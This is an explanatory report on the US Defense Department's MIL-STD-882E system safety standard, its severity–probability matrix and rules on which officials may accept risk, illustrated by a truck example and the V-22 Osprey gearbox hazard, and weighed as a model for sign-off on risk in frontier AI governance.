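# MIL-STD-882E and tiered risk acceptance as a model for AI governance

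## What is MIL-STD-882E, and why do people compare it with AI safety policy?

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, the engineering discipline of finding hazards in a system early and removing or reducing them throughout its life. "MIL-STD" stands for military standard, and the E marks the fifth revision of a document first published in 1969. The standard covers hardware and software from design and testing through use to disposal, and it binds the companies that build military equipment mainly through their contracts. People outside the military are interested in its rule for danger that remains after engineers have done what they can. A named official must accept that danger on the record before anyone is exposed to it, and department policy requires a more senior official to accept a worse danger.

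### Hazard, mishap, risk and residual risk

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), defines its terms more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property, or the environment. Risk is the combination of a mishap's severity and probability.

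Suppose the Army is buying a supply truck whose fuel line runs close to the hot exhaust. The hazard is the fuel line's closeness to the exhaust. The mishap would be a fire that kills the driver. The risk is the severity of that fire combined with its likelihood over the truck's life. Engineers can reroute the line and fit a heat shield, which makes a fire much less likely. But the truck still has to carry fuel and its engine still gets hot, so some risk remains. Someone must accept this residual risk before the Army can use the truck.

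The term "residual risk" comes from the previous revision, D, of the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), which defined residual mishap risk as the risk that remains after engineers have applied or exhausted every mitigation technique. Revision E drops that entry and instead defines initial risk, the first assessment, which serves as a fixed baseline; target risk, the level the program manager plans to reach; and event risk, the risk from a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test or the system's first operational use. Event risk is more demanding because each rating applies to one version of a system on one occasion. "Residual risk" is still the most convenient name for the risk that somebody has to accept.

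The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition is circular as a criterion of safety and makes sense only as a rule about who decides, because it sets no limit on deaths or the odds of failure. Similarly, the standard defines the aim of system safety as acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. An official who signs for a large risk has therefore complied with the standard, provided that the official had the authority, knew the rating and left a record.

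### From 1969 to revision E

In their 2005 slides, *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, Bob McAllister of the Air Force and Jimmy Turner of Raytheon, a defense contractor, wrote that safety analysis was done after the fact until a 1962 Air Force document set requirements for ballistic missiles and a 1966 specification extended them to aircraft, space systems and electronics. The first MIL-STD-882 followed on July 15, 1969. It was 22 pages long, according to *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*, a catalogue entry from the document seller Document Center, and it defined levels of hazard but had no table combining severity and probability.

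The sign-off scheme developed over several revisions. Revision A (1977) introduced probability levels and risk acceptance. Revision B (1984) put risk tables in an appendix and defined individual safety tasks that the government could write into a contract. Revision C (1993) combined the hardware and software tasks, established levels of risk acceptance, and gave numerical probability bands as an example. According to McAllister and Turner, a committee picked such numbers, and the one-in-a-million figure for the rarest level came from munitions work, where it seemed out of reach.

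Revision D, in February 2000, removed much of this. The Pentagon was then pursuing acquisition reform, which in this case meant telling contractors what to achieve and leaving the method to them. D kept a short core of eight steps and moved C's task descriptions to a separate reference called the Defense Acquisition Deskbook. It also dropped the software criticality matrix, a table for deciding how closely to examine each piece of software. Five years later McAllister and Turner reported that people considered the result too watered-down, and concluded, "We overdid it." They were arguing for a replacement, so they had reason to stress D's faults, but the foreword to E also records that government and industry had asked for the tasks back.

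Revision E, issued in May 2012, restored four series of tasks, covering management, analysis, evaluation and verification, and added new ones, including an analysis of hazards that arise when several systems work together. It brought back a probability level for eliminated hazards, added software rules to the mandatory text, and raised the dollar values in the severity scale. It also increased the number of defined terms from 14 in revision D to 49. The tasks are still optional. When a contract cites the standard without naming any task, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor.

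The department issued Change 1 to revision E on September 27, 2023, to add the protection of civilians. A 2022 action plan had called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch. The edits are modest. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists a new definition of civilian harm, a mention in the foreword, a mention among the examples of requirements that a program must identify, and some tidying of the text. None of the listed changes alters the severity or probability tables, so Change 1 did not create a separate grade for civilian harm.

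### The planned revision F

Work on a successor began in February 2021, when Pentagon standards officials decided to set up a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group. The group could recommend revising 882E, or cancelling it and adopting a standard from outside government, which federal law requires agencies to prefer where that is lawful and practical. According to Lori Hales, an analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, the group listed 31 outside standards and ten elements that any replacement must contain, including compatible risk assessment with a formal requirement for risk acceptance. Only GEIA-STD-0010, from the engineering society SAE International, looked viable, and the group rejected it in December 2022. Hales gave several reasons, including that it had no mandatory risk matrix, too little detail on who may accept risk, and no requirement for approval before people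 face a hazard. The Pentagon's specialists evidently regard formal sign-off on risk as essential to a system safety standard.

In March 2023 the Defense Standardization Council, which has to approve the outcome, told the group to canvass outside standards bodies again and to list the gaps in 882E. The group expected the gap review to take two or three months. In October 2024 DeLuca and Vega (2024), two officials of the Pentagon's engineering office, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the review had found 62 gaps and that voting members were still going through them in a series of six meetings. They did not list the gaps. If the group recommends a revision and the council approves, the Air Force will write 882F in increments and then decide what goes into an 882G.

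In June 2026, GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 as the current version. There is little reason to expect revision F soon, since McAllister and Turner had hoped to see revision E in print by the end of 2005 and it was not published until 2012.

It is unclear whether F will cover AI. None of the 49 definitions in the 2012 text covers artificial intelligence or machine learning; the closest is a category for software that controls hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is on the working group's organization chart. On its web page *System Safety Engineering*, the department's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), calls it imperative to develop the discipline further because of autonomous systems, AI features and the growing volume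 and complexity of software. The department already applies system safety to such systems. Its directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for designs with appropriate system safety, as DeLuca and Vega (2024) note in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*.

### The eight elements of the process

Section 4 of the standard sets out the process every program must follow. Its elements run in this order, though teams often repeat some of them.

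1. Document the approach. The program manager, the government official who runs the program, and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards and how officials will accept risks. They also set up a hazard tracking system, the log that records each hazard with its ratings, mitigations, status and acceptances.
2. Identify hazards. Engineers examine the hardware, the software, the points where people interact with the system and its intended use, over its whole life. For the truck they would also study fires in older trucks, since the standard tells them to use mishap data and lessons from similar systems.
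3. Assess the risk. The team gives each hazard a severity category and a probability level, and a table turns the pair into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.
4. Identify mitigation measures. The team estimates how much each possible measure would help, following a fixed order of preference: remove the hazard by design, alter the design to reduce it, add engineered safety features, add warning devices, and only then turn to signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.
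5. Reduce the risk. The team chooses among the measures by cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and puts the chosen ones into effect.
6. Verify the reduction. Through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, the team confirms that the measures are in place and that they work.
7. Accept the risk. Before people, equipment or the environment face a known hazard, the risk acceptance authority, meaning the official entitled to decide at that risk level, formally accepts what remains. For Serious and High risks the user representative, the command that speaks for those who will be exposed, must first concur.
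8. Manage risk over the life cycle. Once the system is in service, the program office keeps the log current as the software, users and missions change. If a new hazard turns up, or an old one proves worse than the team thought, an official has to accept the risk afresh.

The order of preference in the fourth element contributes a lot to safety. Training a driver to watch for smoke is cheap, and a program short of money will be tempted to stop there. The Department of Defense tells programs to avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment when a mishap could fall in either of the two worst severity categories. It also bars them from using such measures to rate a hazard as eliminated.

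Most of this was already in revision D. Gill (2012) compared the two revisions' elements in *MIL-STD-882E* and judged that the fundamentals had not changed. I would add one difference in how risk is accepted. Revision D, published twelve years earlier, only required the accepting official to include the system's user in the review. Revision E requires the user representative to formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, which gives the side exposed to the risk something close to a veto.

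### Where AI developers come in

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. These frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon needs tighter security around its files and filters on its answers before the public can use it.

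Those safeguards leave some risk, just as the heat shield does. Some users will get past the filters, and the knowledge that lets a model explain virology to a medical student could also help a poisoner. The company can withhold the model, or someone can decide that the remaining risk is worth taking. The Army faces the same decision with its truck, and must settle who may accept a danger that nobody can remove. For decades the military has had written rules for this, with grades of danger, a rank of official who may accept each grade, and a record of who signed. The comparison appeals to people who worry that an AI company may make the decision informally, under pressure to launch. But it is imperfect, because the word "mishap" covers unintentional harm, while much of the concern about AI is about people who would use a model to do harm on purpose. The truck's drivers also serve in the organization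 that accepts the risk, unlike most people whom an AI model could hurt.

Whether the scheme could do the job for AI depends on questions like these:

- How does the standard match a risk to an official, and what have officials done with that power in practice?
- Who decides inside AI companies now, and how would a tiered sign-off work there?
- The top severity category starts at a single death. Is it any use for outcomes that could kill millions, or everyone?
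- Can anyone put a probability on a hazard that has no history of failures, and if not, can a required amount of analysis and testing take its place?
- Who could concur on behalf of a public that never agreed to the exposure?
- When may a developer treat a hazard as closed, and how much can a model change before somebody has to accept its risks again?
- Which parts of the scheme should AI governance adopt, and which should it leave to the military?

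## How does the standard decide who may accept a risk?

MIL-STD-882E sorts risks into four levels but does not name the officials who may accept them. It sorts them with three tables in its mandatory text, one for severity, one for probability and one that combines the two. A separate Pentagon instruction matches each level with a rank of official.

### From a hazard to a risk level

The engineering team first assigns the mishap a severity category based on what it could do to people, the environment and budgets. Meeting the criterion for any one of these is enough to put the mishap in a category.

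| Severity category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
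| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness costing no work days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The Department of Defense's measure of monetary loss includes broken equipment, environmental clean-up, the cost of injuries, and any fines the program can foresee.

The team then chooses a probability level. The standard describes each level both for a single item, such as one truck, and for the whole fleet. An appendix gives example numerical ranges for the levels.

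| Probability level | Single item, over its life | Whole fleet | Example band (Appendix A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected | 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 |
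| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one can assume it may not happen | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Eliminated (F) | Incapable of occurring | Incapable of occurring | None |

Only the verbal descriptions are mandatory. The appendix is guidance, although the mandatory text also defines Improbable as generally less than one in a million. A team should generally prefer representative data on how often the mishap happens, but must rely on the verbal descriptions if it has no such data. The program must document any numerical definitions it uses.

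Three of the probability bands each cover a factor of ten, but Remote covers a factor of a thousand. McAllister and Turner explained that there were too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so the committee skipped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

The third table combines the two ratings into a risk level.

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
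|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

A mishap that could kill someone never rates below Medium unless the hazard has been eliminated. Medium is a broad level that covers both a fatal accident with a probability below one in a million and a minor injury that happens frequently.

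### From a risk level to an official

The 2012 text of the standard refers readers to DoD Instruction 5000.02 for the officials who may accept each level of risk. In November 2020 the department moved that rule into the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), or DoD Instruction 5000.88. Three years later, in Change 1, the department removed the instruction's number from the standard's scope and referred to applicable instructions instead. The Pentagon can therefore change who may accept risks without revising the standard, but an organization that copied only the standard would have a way to grade risks and no rule for who may accept them.

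The 2020 instruction sets three ranks:

- The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a military service such as the Air Force, accepts High risks. The Defense Acquisition Executive, the equivalent official for the whole department, may do so instead.
- An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, accepts Serious risks.
- The program manager accepts Medium and Low risks.

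When several services share a program, the lead service has the authority to accept the program's risks, but it still needs the user representative's concurrence for Serious and High risks.

These ranks have long been stable. A briefing by the U.S. Air Force (2005) already assigned High risks to the component acquisition executive and Serious risks to the program executive officer, and the department repeated the same three ranks in its 2013 and 2020 instructions.

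The program manager may accept 11 of the 20 combinations of severity and probability in the matrix, not counting the Eliminated column. These are the combinations rated Medium or Low, so the distinction between those levels does not affect who decides. The program manager is also accountable for the program's cost and schedule, so the official with the most direct interest in finishing on time accepts most kinds of risk.

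### The 2025 and 2026 acquisition reforms

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the middle rank in November 2025, replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives (PAEs). His memo eliminated program executive offices and gave the department two years to move all major acquisition work to the new model, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

The services are at different stages of replacing program executive officers (PEOs) with portfolio acquisition executives (PAEs). The Air Force redesignated five officials as PAEs in January 2026 and the rest by July 4, according to *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*, published by AFLCMC, the center that manages most of the service's aircraft and weapons programs. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives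 (PAEs)* (2026) instructs staff to treat the two titles as synonymous in the Air Force's acquisition process guide until the underlying policies change. The U.S. Navy has named three interim PAEs and says they have broader scope and authority than the officers they replace.

These announcements concern titles, portfolios and reporting lines. The 2020 instruction assigns Serious risks to an official at "program executive officer-level", which is loose enough to cover a PAE, so the likeliest reading is that PAEs now accept Serious risks and the other two ranks are unchanged. There are two places where this is less clear:

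- The Army has added another layer. One of its PAEs now has three "capability program executives" working under him, as the U.S. Army's *Portfolio Acquisition Fires Activates Three Capability Program Executives (CPEs)* (2026) reports. Either rank could plausibly count as the old program executive officer level.
- Some Air Force programs, including the F-47 fighter, now sit outside the usual chain. PAEs working on them report to an official named White, who reports to the deputy defense secretary, while other PAEs report to the service's acquisition executive, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The 2020 instruction has no rank that corresponds to White's, so it is uncertain who accepts a High risk on the F-47.

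The reforms' effect on incentives may matter more than the new titles. In the Army, a single PAE now controls requirements, testing and sustainment as well as acquisition, according to the U.S. Army's *The Army's 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities*. If PAEs do accept Serious risks, the same person oversees the tests that inform a risk's rating and decides whether to accept the risk. Hegseth's memo also requires scorecards that track how long each portfolio takes to get equipment into the field, which gives that person a reason to accept risks quickly.

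### Acceptance before exposure

An official must accept a known risk before anyone faces it, including people who test the equipment, so a program may need a signature years before the system enters service.

After fatal accidents, the Pentagon issued a policy memo in March 2007 that required officials to accept a risk before exposure to it. Under the older practice, officials accepted only the risk left over once every planned fix was in place, usually just before or just after a system entered service. *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (Forbes, 2014), a briefing from Air Force headquarters, describes two problems with that practice. Crews and test teams faced hazards that no senior official had reviewed, and by the time senior officials were asked to accept the risk, they had few other options. The fatal accidents involved aircraft that flew tests without all their planned safety measures,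 and tactical vehicles that troops drove in combat while engineers were still working to reduce a High risk of rollover. Revision E has no entry for "residual risk" because of the 2007 change.

Risk acceptance should also expire. Forbes ties its duration to the length of a test, the time needed to install a fix, or the remaining life of the system if nobody plans further fixes. In a 2012 conference briefing, Gill added that each acceptance applies only to a given configuration and way of operating the system.

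The rule is hard to follow when a new hazard turns up in equipment that is already in use. Taken literally, the Air Force would have to ground every affected aircraft until someone signed. Its solution for High risks, as Forbes describes it, has several steps:

1. The program manager notifies the component acquisition executive and the user representative within 24 hours of recognizing the risk.
2. The notification itself creates an interim acceptance, typically for several days, unless either of them objects.
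3. Before that period ends, the program manager submits a fuller request for a longer acceptance, also with an end date.
4. If the two officials do not agree to accept the risk, the Air Force has to ground the system until the program lowers it.

For those first days, an official who doesn't respond is treated as having accepted the risk. This is a significant exception to the principle that a named official makes a deliberate decision, but the High risk does at least reach a senior official within a day.

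A second exception is for combat and other operations. The process covers risks that come from the system itself, and an operational commander can always take on the risk of a particular event if the mission is critical enough.

### One truck fire, three signers

In the supply truck example, a fire that kills the driver is Catastrophic however likely it is. Suppose three teams estimate the chance of a fatal fire over one truck's life, and the Army plans to buy 10,000 trucks. The last column is each team's estimate multiplied by the size of the fleet.

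| Estimate per truck | Probability level | Risk level | Who accepts it | Expected fatal fires in 10,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive | 20 |
| 5 in 10,000 | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer level | 5 |
| 5 in 10 million | Improbable | Medium | Program manager | 0.005 |

As a fatal accident becomes less likely, the authority to accept its risk drops from the head of a service's acquisition arm to the manager of one program, even though the driver would die in either case. This makes sense because almost any vehicle could kill someone in some way, and a senior official who had to review every remote possibility would have too little time to study the likely ones.

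The uneven steps are a problem. Cutting the estimate by a factor of four, from the first row to the second, moves the decision down one rank, and cutting it by a further factor of a thousand moves it down one more. Within the Remote band, an estimate of one in a million implies a 1% chance of a single death across the fleet, while an estimate just under 1 in 1,000 implies almost ten deaths, yet both risks are Serious and go to the same official.

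Small differences near a boundary can also change who may accept a risk. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 is High and an estimate of 9 in 10,000 is Serious, yet few teams could tell those two apart for a new vehicle. The estimators work in the program office, according to Forbes, so the program manager's own staff produce the number that determines whether the manager may accept the risk.

The risk level can also depend on whether a team uses the verbal descriptions or the numerical bands. A fire with odds of 2 in 1,000 per truck is Occasional by the numerical bands. But the verbal description of Occasional for a single item is "likely to occur sometime", and a 0.2% chance is not likely in the ordinary sense. A team using the verbal descriptions would probably call the fire Remote, which makes the risk Serious instead of High. The team might switch back to Occasional if it looked at the fleet column,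 because 20 fires among 10,000 trucks fits "will occur several times".

The unit of exposure makes an even larger difference. The appendix lets a program measure mishaps per item, flight hour, mile or year, among other choices, and the example bands do not change with the unit. If each truck runs for 10,000 hours over its life, a risk of 2 in 1,000 per truck is about 2 in 10 million per hour, which is below one in a million. If the program applied the bands to hours, the same fire would be Improbable, and the program manager could accept a risk that would otherwise need acceptance at the top of the service. The appendix advises programs to define the size of the fleet, but it does not specify which unit to use for which kind of hazard. A reviewer would have to notice that 20 expected deaths do not fit the description of an Improbable event.

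### A High risk is still an acceptable risk

Officials can accept a risk in any cell of the matrix, though a worse rating requires a higher-ranking signer. Fires that continually killed drivers across the fleet would be rated Catastrophic and Frequent, the worst rating available, but the component acquisition executive could still accept the risk if the user representative concurred. The only outside limit is that the standard does not override laws and regulations.

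Forbes says that if either the risk acceptance authority or the user representative finds a risk unacceptable, the test or fielding should not proceed until the program has lowered the risk. Gill notes that the acceptance authority may refuse a risk even after the user representative has agreed to it. For equipment already in service, though, refusal can mean grounding the fleet, which she describes as generally unacceptable to the warfighter.

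This design's strength is its flexibility, since a ban on the worst cells could force the Army to park a vehicle that troops need in combat, even when going without it would be more dangerous. But it depends entirely on one or two people being willing to refuse. An AI developer that adopted the matrix unchanged would likewise have no rating at which it had to stop, and would have to write any such limit separately.

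### Changing the tables

Programs must use the standard's definitions and matrix unless they get formal approval for an alternative under their own service's policy. Any alternative has to derive from the three original tables.

The Air Force rule that Forbes presented in 2014 is stricter. A program may add numbers to the probability levels if they suit the system and are consistent with the verbal definitions, which should rule out the per-hour trick with the truck. A program may not change the severity definitions. Any other change to the matrix needs approval from the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may enter its next phase.

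Forbes wanted severity fixed so that High and Serious would be consistent across programs. He argued that bringing the component acquisition executive a High risk would not be credible unless it involved loss of life, losses above $10 million or irreversible environmental damage. The goal makes sense, but the matrix does not meet his test, because it rates a Critical mishap as High when it is Frequent or Probable. By definition, a Critical mishap involves none of those three harms.

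The U.S. Air Force requires a single matrix, which follows the standard's own, for deciding whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Under an airworthiness bulletin, teams that choose a probability level by its verbal description must also consider the matching numerical range, which should catch some mismatches between words and numbers.

Other local rules depart further from the standard. The U.S. Air Force lets the commander of the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test site, accept High risks without consulting anyone outside the complex beforehand. Higher-level safety offices learn of the decision within five working days afterward. The site's matrix also relabels the standard's Serious level as Medium, so a reader who assumed the standard's meaning would underestimate the risk. The department's three ranks apply to programs that develop and buy equipment, which may explain why a test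 site has its own arrangement.

With this many layers of policy, staff can be unsure who should sign. At the U.S. Air Force's Life Cycle Management Center, they take the question to the center's system safety manager, who consults higher headquarters and returns with direction (U.S. Air Force, 2023). The center also keeps a database of the risks that component acquisition executives and program executive officers have accepted, so that safety offices above it can check each risk's current status.

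## How have defense officials used the power to accept risk?

The V-22 Osprey has the fullest public record of officials using, and failing to use, the power to accept risk. The Osprey is a tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors point up for takeoff and landing and swing forward for fast level flight. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all fly it. A single Joint Program Office manages it for all three within Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys and maintains the Navy's aircraft.

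Four fatal Osprey accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and NAVAIR each reviewed the aircraft and released their findings on December 12, 2025. The public knows this much about the Osprey because of those deaths. Officials accept many risks that never lead to an accident or make the news, so the case is better evidence of how the scheme can fail than of how often it does.

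### The 79 risk assessments

In naval aviation, a system safety risk assessment rates one hazard on one aircraft and gives officials the basis for accepting it. The program office has identified 79 of these assessments for the Osprey since 2010. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to two House subcommittees, breaks them down by their status in June 2025.

| Status | Number | What the program office means by it |
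|---|---|---|
| Closed | 45 | It has finished its mitigations and accepted the residual risk |
| Open | 19 | It has identified the risk but not yet analyzed it or responded with a mitigation |
| Monitor, specific to the Osprey | 9 | It is studying trends before it decides on a response |
| Monitor, general to military flying | 6 | It has accepted the risk, such as bird strikes, for the life of the program |

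According to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), 28 risks were unresolved, excluding the six general risks. The 28 had a median age of about nine years, and 17 of them had been unresolved for six to 14 years.

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported how NAVAIR's reviewers rated the unresolved risks. They rated 12 hazards Catastrophic and Remote (I-D in naval documents) and 16 Catastrophic and Improbable (I-E). GAO's count of 28 excludes general aviation risks and NAVAIR's 28 exclude one Critical hazard, so the two lists may not match. No other naval aircraft has as many unresolved I-D risks. The F-35 fighter has more unresolved Catastrophic risks in total, but only two are I-D.

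Six of the twelve I-D hazards have occurred in flight. They account for 74 events over the life of the program, three of them catastrophic.

### The accident rates and a critic of GAO

Moldafsky counted an accident as serious if it caused death, permanent disability, extensive hospitalization, at least $600,000 in damage or the loss of the aircraft. Marine Corps Ospreys averaged about 8.6 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022, and 13.9 in 2023 and 2024. The Air Force's rate rose from 50.6 to 88.7 over the same periods, but it owns only about 50 Ospreys, so a few accidents change its rate a lot. Its Osprey had the highest rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of the nine years that GAO analyzed. The Navy's version had no serious accidents through fiscal year 2024.

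*Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), a critique on the defense website SLDinfo, objects that GAO added up accidents with very different causes and treated the total as a property of the aircraft. It also objects to the sharp distinction between "system" risks (failures of the airframe and engines) and "non-system" risks (such as overstretched maintainers, cannibalized parts and too few training hours).

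The complaint about accident totals is fair when judging risk acceptance. Human error in operating the aircraft accounted for 138 of the 242 causes that investigators reported for serious accidents, and materiel failure for 73, so a rising accident rate does not show that unresolved hardware hazards caused the rise. Hardware matters more in the worst accidents. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) reports NAVAIR's finding that materiel failure caused or contributed to seven of the 12 most severe Osprey accidents since 2022. Military Times' *V-22 Osprey at risk of more catastrophic mishaps, Navy review finds* (2025) concedes the point made by the aircraft's defenders that the Marine Corps version has a lower mishap rate than fleet averages. GAO found the opposite for recent years, so the comparison seems to depend on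 which accidents and years one counts.

The program office drew the line between system and non-system risks, so the complaint about that line is aimed at the wrong organization. When Osprey units raised maintenance and aircrew problems as top safety concerns, the office ruled them outside the scope of its process because the services control personnel and training. GAO wants a single process that covers both kinds of risk. A risk outside the process never gets a rating, which the scheme needs to determine who should sign for it.

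### How a fatal hazard came to rate Serious or Medium

The 28 unresolved Osprey risks that GAO listed were all rated Serious or Medium, so none had to go to the Navy's head of acquisition. Even a Catastrophic hazard rates below High if its probability is Remote or lower. The rule allowed the program manager to decide alone whether to accept the 16 I-E hazards, each of which could destroy an aircraft and kill everyone aboard.

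As with the supply truck, the risk rating depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Osprey engineers estimate catastrophic failures per flight hour and put the boundary between Remote and Improbable at one per million hours. Under the example bands in the standard's appendix, a Catastrophic hazard measured this way would rate High only if it destroyed at least one aircraft every 1,000 hours. The fleet flies roughly 40,000 hours a year, so that rate would mean losing about 40 Ospreys annually. A program can set tighter bands, and the Osprey's actual boundary for High may be much lower.

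If the engineers had instead measured the risk over the life of one aircraft, the Osprey's gearbox hazard would rate High under the most pessimistic official estimate, and the Navy's component acquisition executive would have to accept the risk. That estimate is about 7.5 catastrophic failures per million flight hours. The fleet of just over 400 aircraft has flown about 840,000 hours, or about 2,000 hours per aircraft. Over those hours, the chance of a catastrophic failure is about 1.5% per aircraft, which the example bands class as Probable.

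Counting per flight hour keeps decisions at a lower rank, though nobody has alleged that the program chose the unit for that purpose. Aviation engineers have good reasons to use it, since it lets them compare aircraft that fly different amounts.

### The gearbox hazard before the 2023 crash

Each Osprey has two proprotor gearboxes, which reduce the engines' rotation to a speed that the rotors can use. Most of the power gears are made of a steel alloy called X-53. Impurities in the steel, called inclusions, can start cracks but are too small for existing inspection techniques to find. If a gearbox fails completely, the aircraft loses thrust on one side and rolls over.

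*Flawed metal & failed communication* (The Air Current, 2024) reports that Bell, Boeing and NAVAIR had known about inclusions in the alloy since 2011. Bell makes the Osprey's drive system, and Boeing is its partner on the aircraft. The first in-flight gear failure that engineers attributed to an inclusion occurred in 2013. Ten such failures occurred before the fatal crash of November 2023. Each set off a cockpit alert for metal chips in the gearbox oil, and all ten crews landed safely.

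Bell's engineers had no trouble with severity, because a failed gearbox could kill everyone aboard. In 2014 they built the probability from three parts:

1. The rate at which inclusions had cracked gears so far.
2. The weight of the gears whose failure would be fatal. Inclusions fall at random in the steel, so a heavier gear is more likely to contain one.
3. The chance that a cracked gear would fail before the pilot landed. The engineers could not predict how long a damaged gearbox would run, and settled on 50%.

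Their results ranged from one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours to more than one per million, crossing the boundary between the Improbable and Remote probability levels. In 2020 they added flight over open water, where a crew may have nowhere to land. They assumed that Navy Ospreys would spend 80% of their time there, which raised the Navy's estimate to nearly eight per million hours. After another team revised the 80% figure downward, a 2022 assessment used 40% and rated its hazard Medium. That assessment covered only gears with a particular manufacturing flaw, so the lower rating does not show that the whole inclusion hazard had decreased.

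Every one of these estimates assumed that pilots would land promptly after a chip alert.

Bell and Boeing sent the program office a formal risk assessment titled "Gear Metal Raw Material Impurities" in 2014, according to *Steel Company Tied to Deadly Air Force Osprey Crash Faced Defective Parts* (2024), which draws on the Air Force's internal investigation of the 2023 crash. Air Force investigators of a later gear failure also found that program officials had known about the problem since 2014, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage* reports. The program office formally accepted the overall inclusion risk in March 2024, according to The Aviationist's account of NAVAIR's review. That was about ten years after the assessment and four months after the hazard had probably killed eight people. An Associated Press story in Newsday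 gives the same date for the acceptance, but it and The Cipher Brief's *Reports reveal unaddressed Osprey risks* also date the assessment to March 2024, which the Air Force's accident investigations contradict.

Apparently nobody signed a risk acceptance in the years between. An Air Force investigator asked the program office's principal for safety whether anyone had completed acceptances with the Air Force for the Serious risks that the 2014 and 2020 assessments identified. "No, I do not," the official replied. "Those risks were not processed."

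| Assessment | What it covered | Rating | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Inclusions in X-53 gears | Serious | "Not processed" |
| 2020 | Inclusions, with flight over water added | Serious | "Not processed" |
| 2022 | Gears with one manufacturing flaw | Medium | Unknown |
| Early 2024 | Overall inclusion risk | Serious | Program office, March 2024 |
| December 2024 | Inclusions, with planned fixes | Serious | Marine, Air Force and Navy commanders signed acknowledgments |

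The investigator asked only about the Air Force, and the public transcript is heavily redacted, so a Navy official may have accepted the risk earlier. The March 2024 date in NAVAIR's review makes that unlikely. The fleet therefore seems to have flown for about a decade with a Serious risk that nobody had accepted. The paperwork that would have brought the gearbox hazard to a senior official stopped inside the program office, so no senior official decided whether to accept the risk.

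### What the crew knew

On November 29, 2023, an Air Force Osprey with eight people aboard was flying to an exercise off southern Japan when the crew got a cockpit message about a metal chip in the left gearbox oil. The flight manual did not require them to react to a first or second message. After a third, it advised them to land "as soon as practical," which left the place and time to the pilot. He kept going until there had been two more messages and a stronger caution, then turned toward an airfield about 15 minutes away, although three closer islands had a usable runway or helipads.

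While the crew waited for other traffic to clear the airfield, they received a message that the chip detector had failed, and the pilot told the others he was less worried. Metal flakes had overwhelmed the detector. The gearbox failed 49 minutes after the first message, and everyone aboard died.

Air Force investigators blamed the gearbox failure and the pilot's decision to continue. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, also listed the program's risk management as a contributing factor. He wrote that safety assessments got "insufficient treatment at the program level" and that the services could not impose their own precautions because the assessments were poorly communicated.

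The engineers assumed in their rating that pilots would land promptly, but the manual allowed pilots to keep flying, and the program office had not widely shared the assessments that showed why landing promptly was so important. An official who accepted the risk based on the 2014 estimate would have underestimated the danger to crews.

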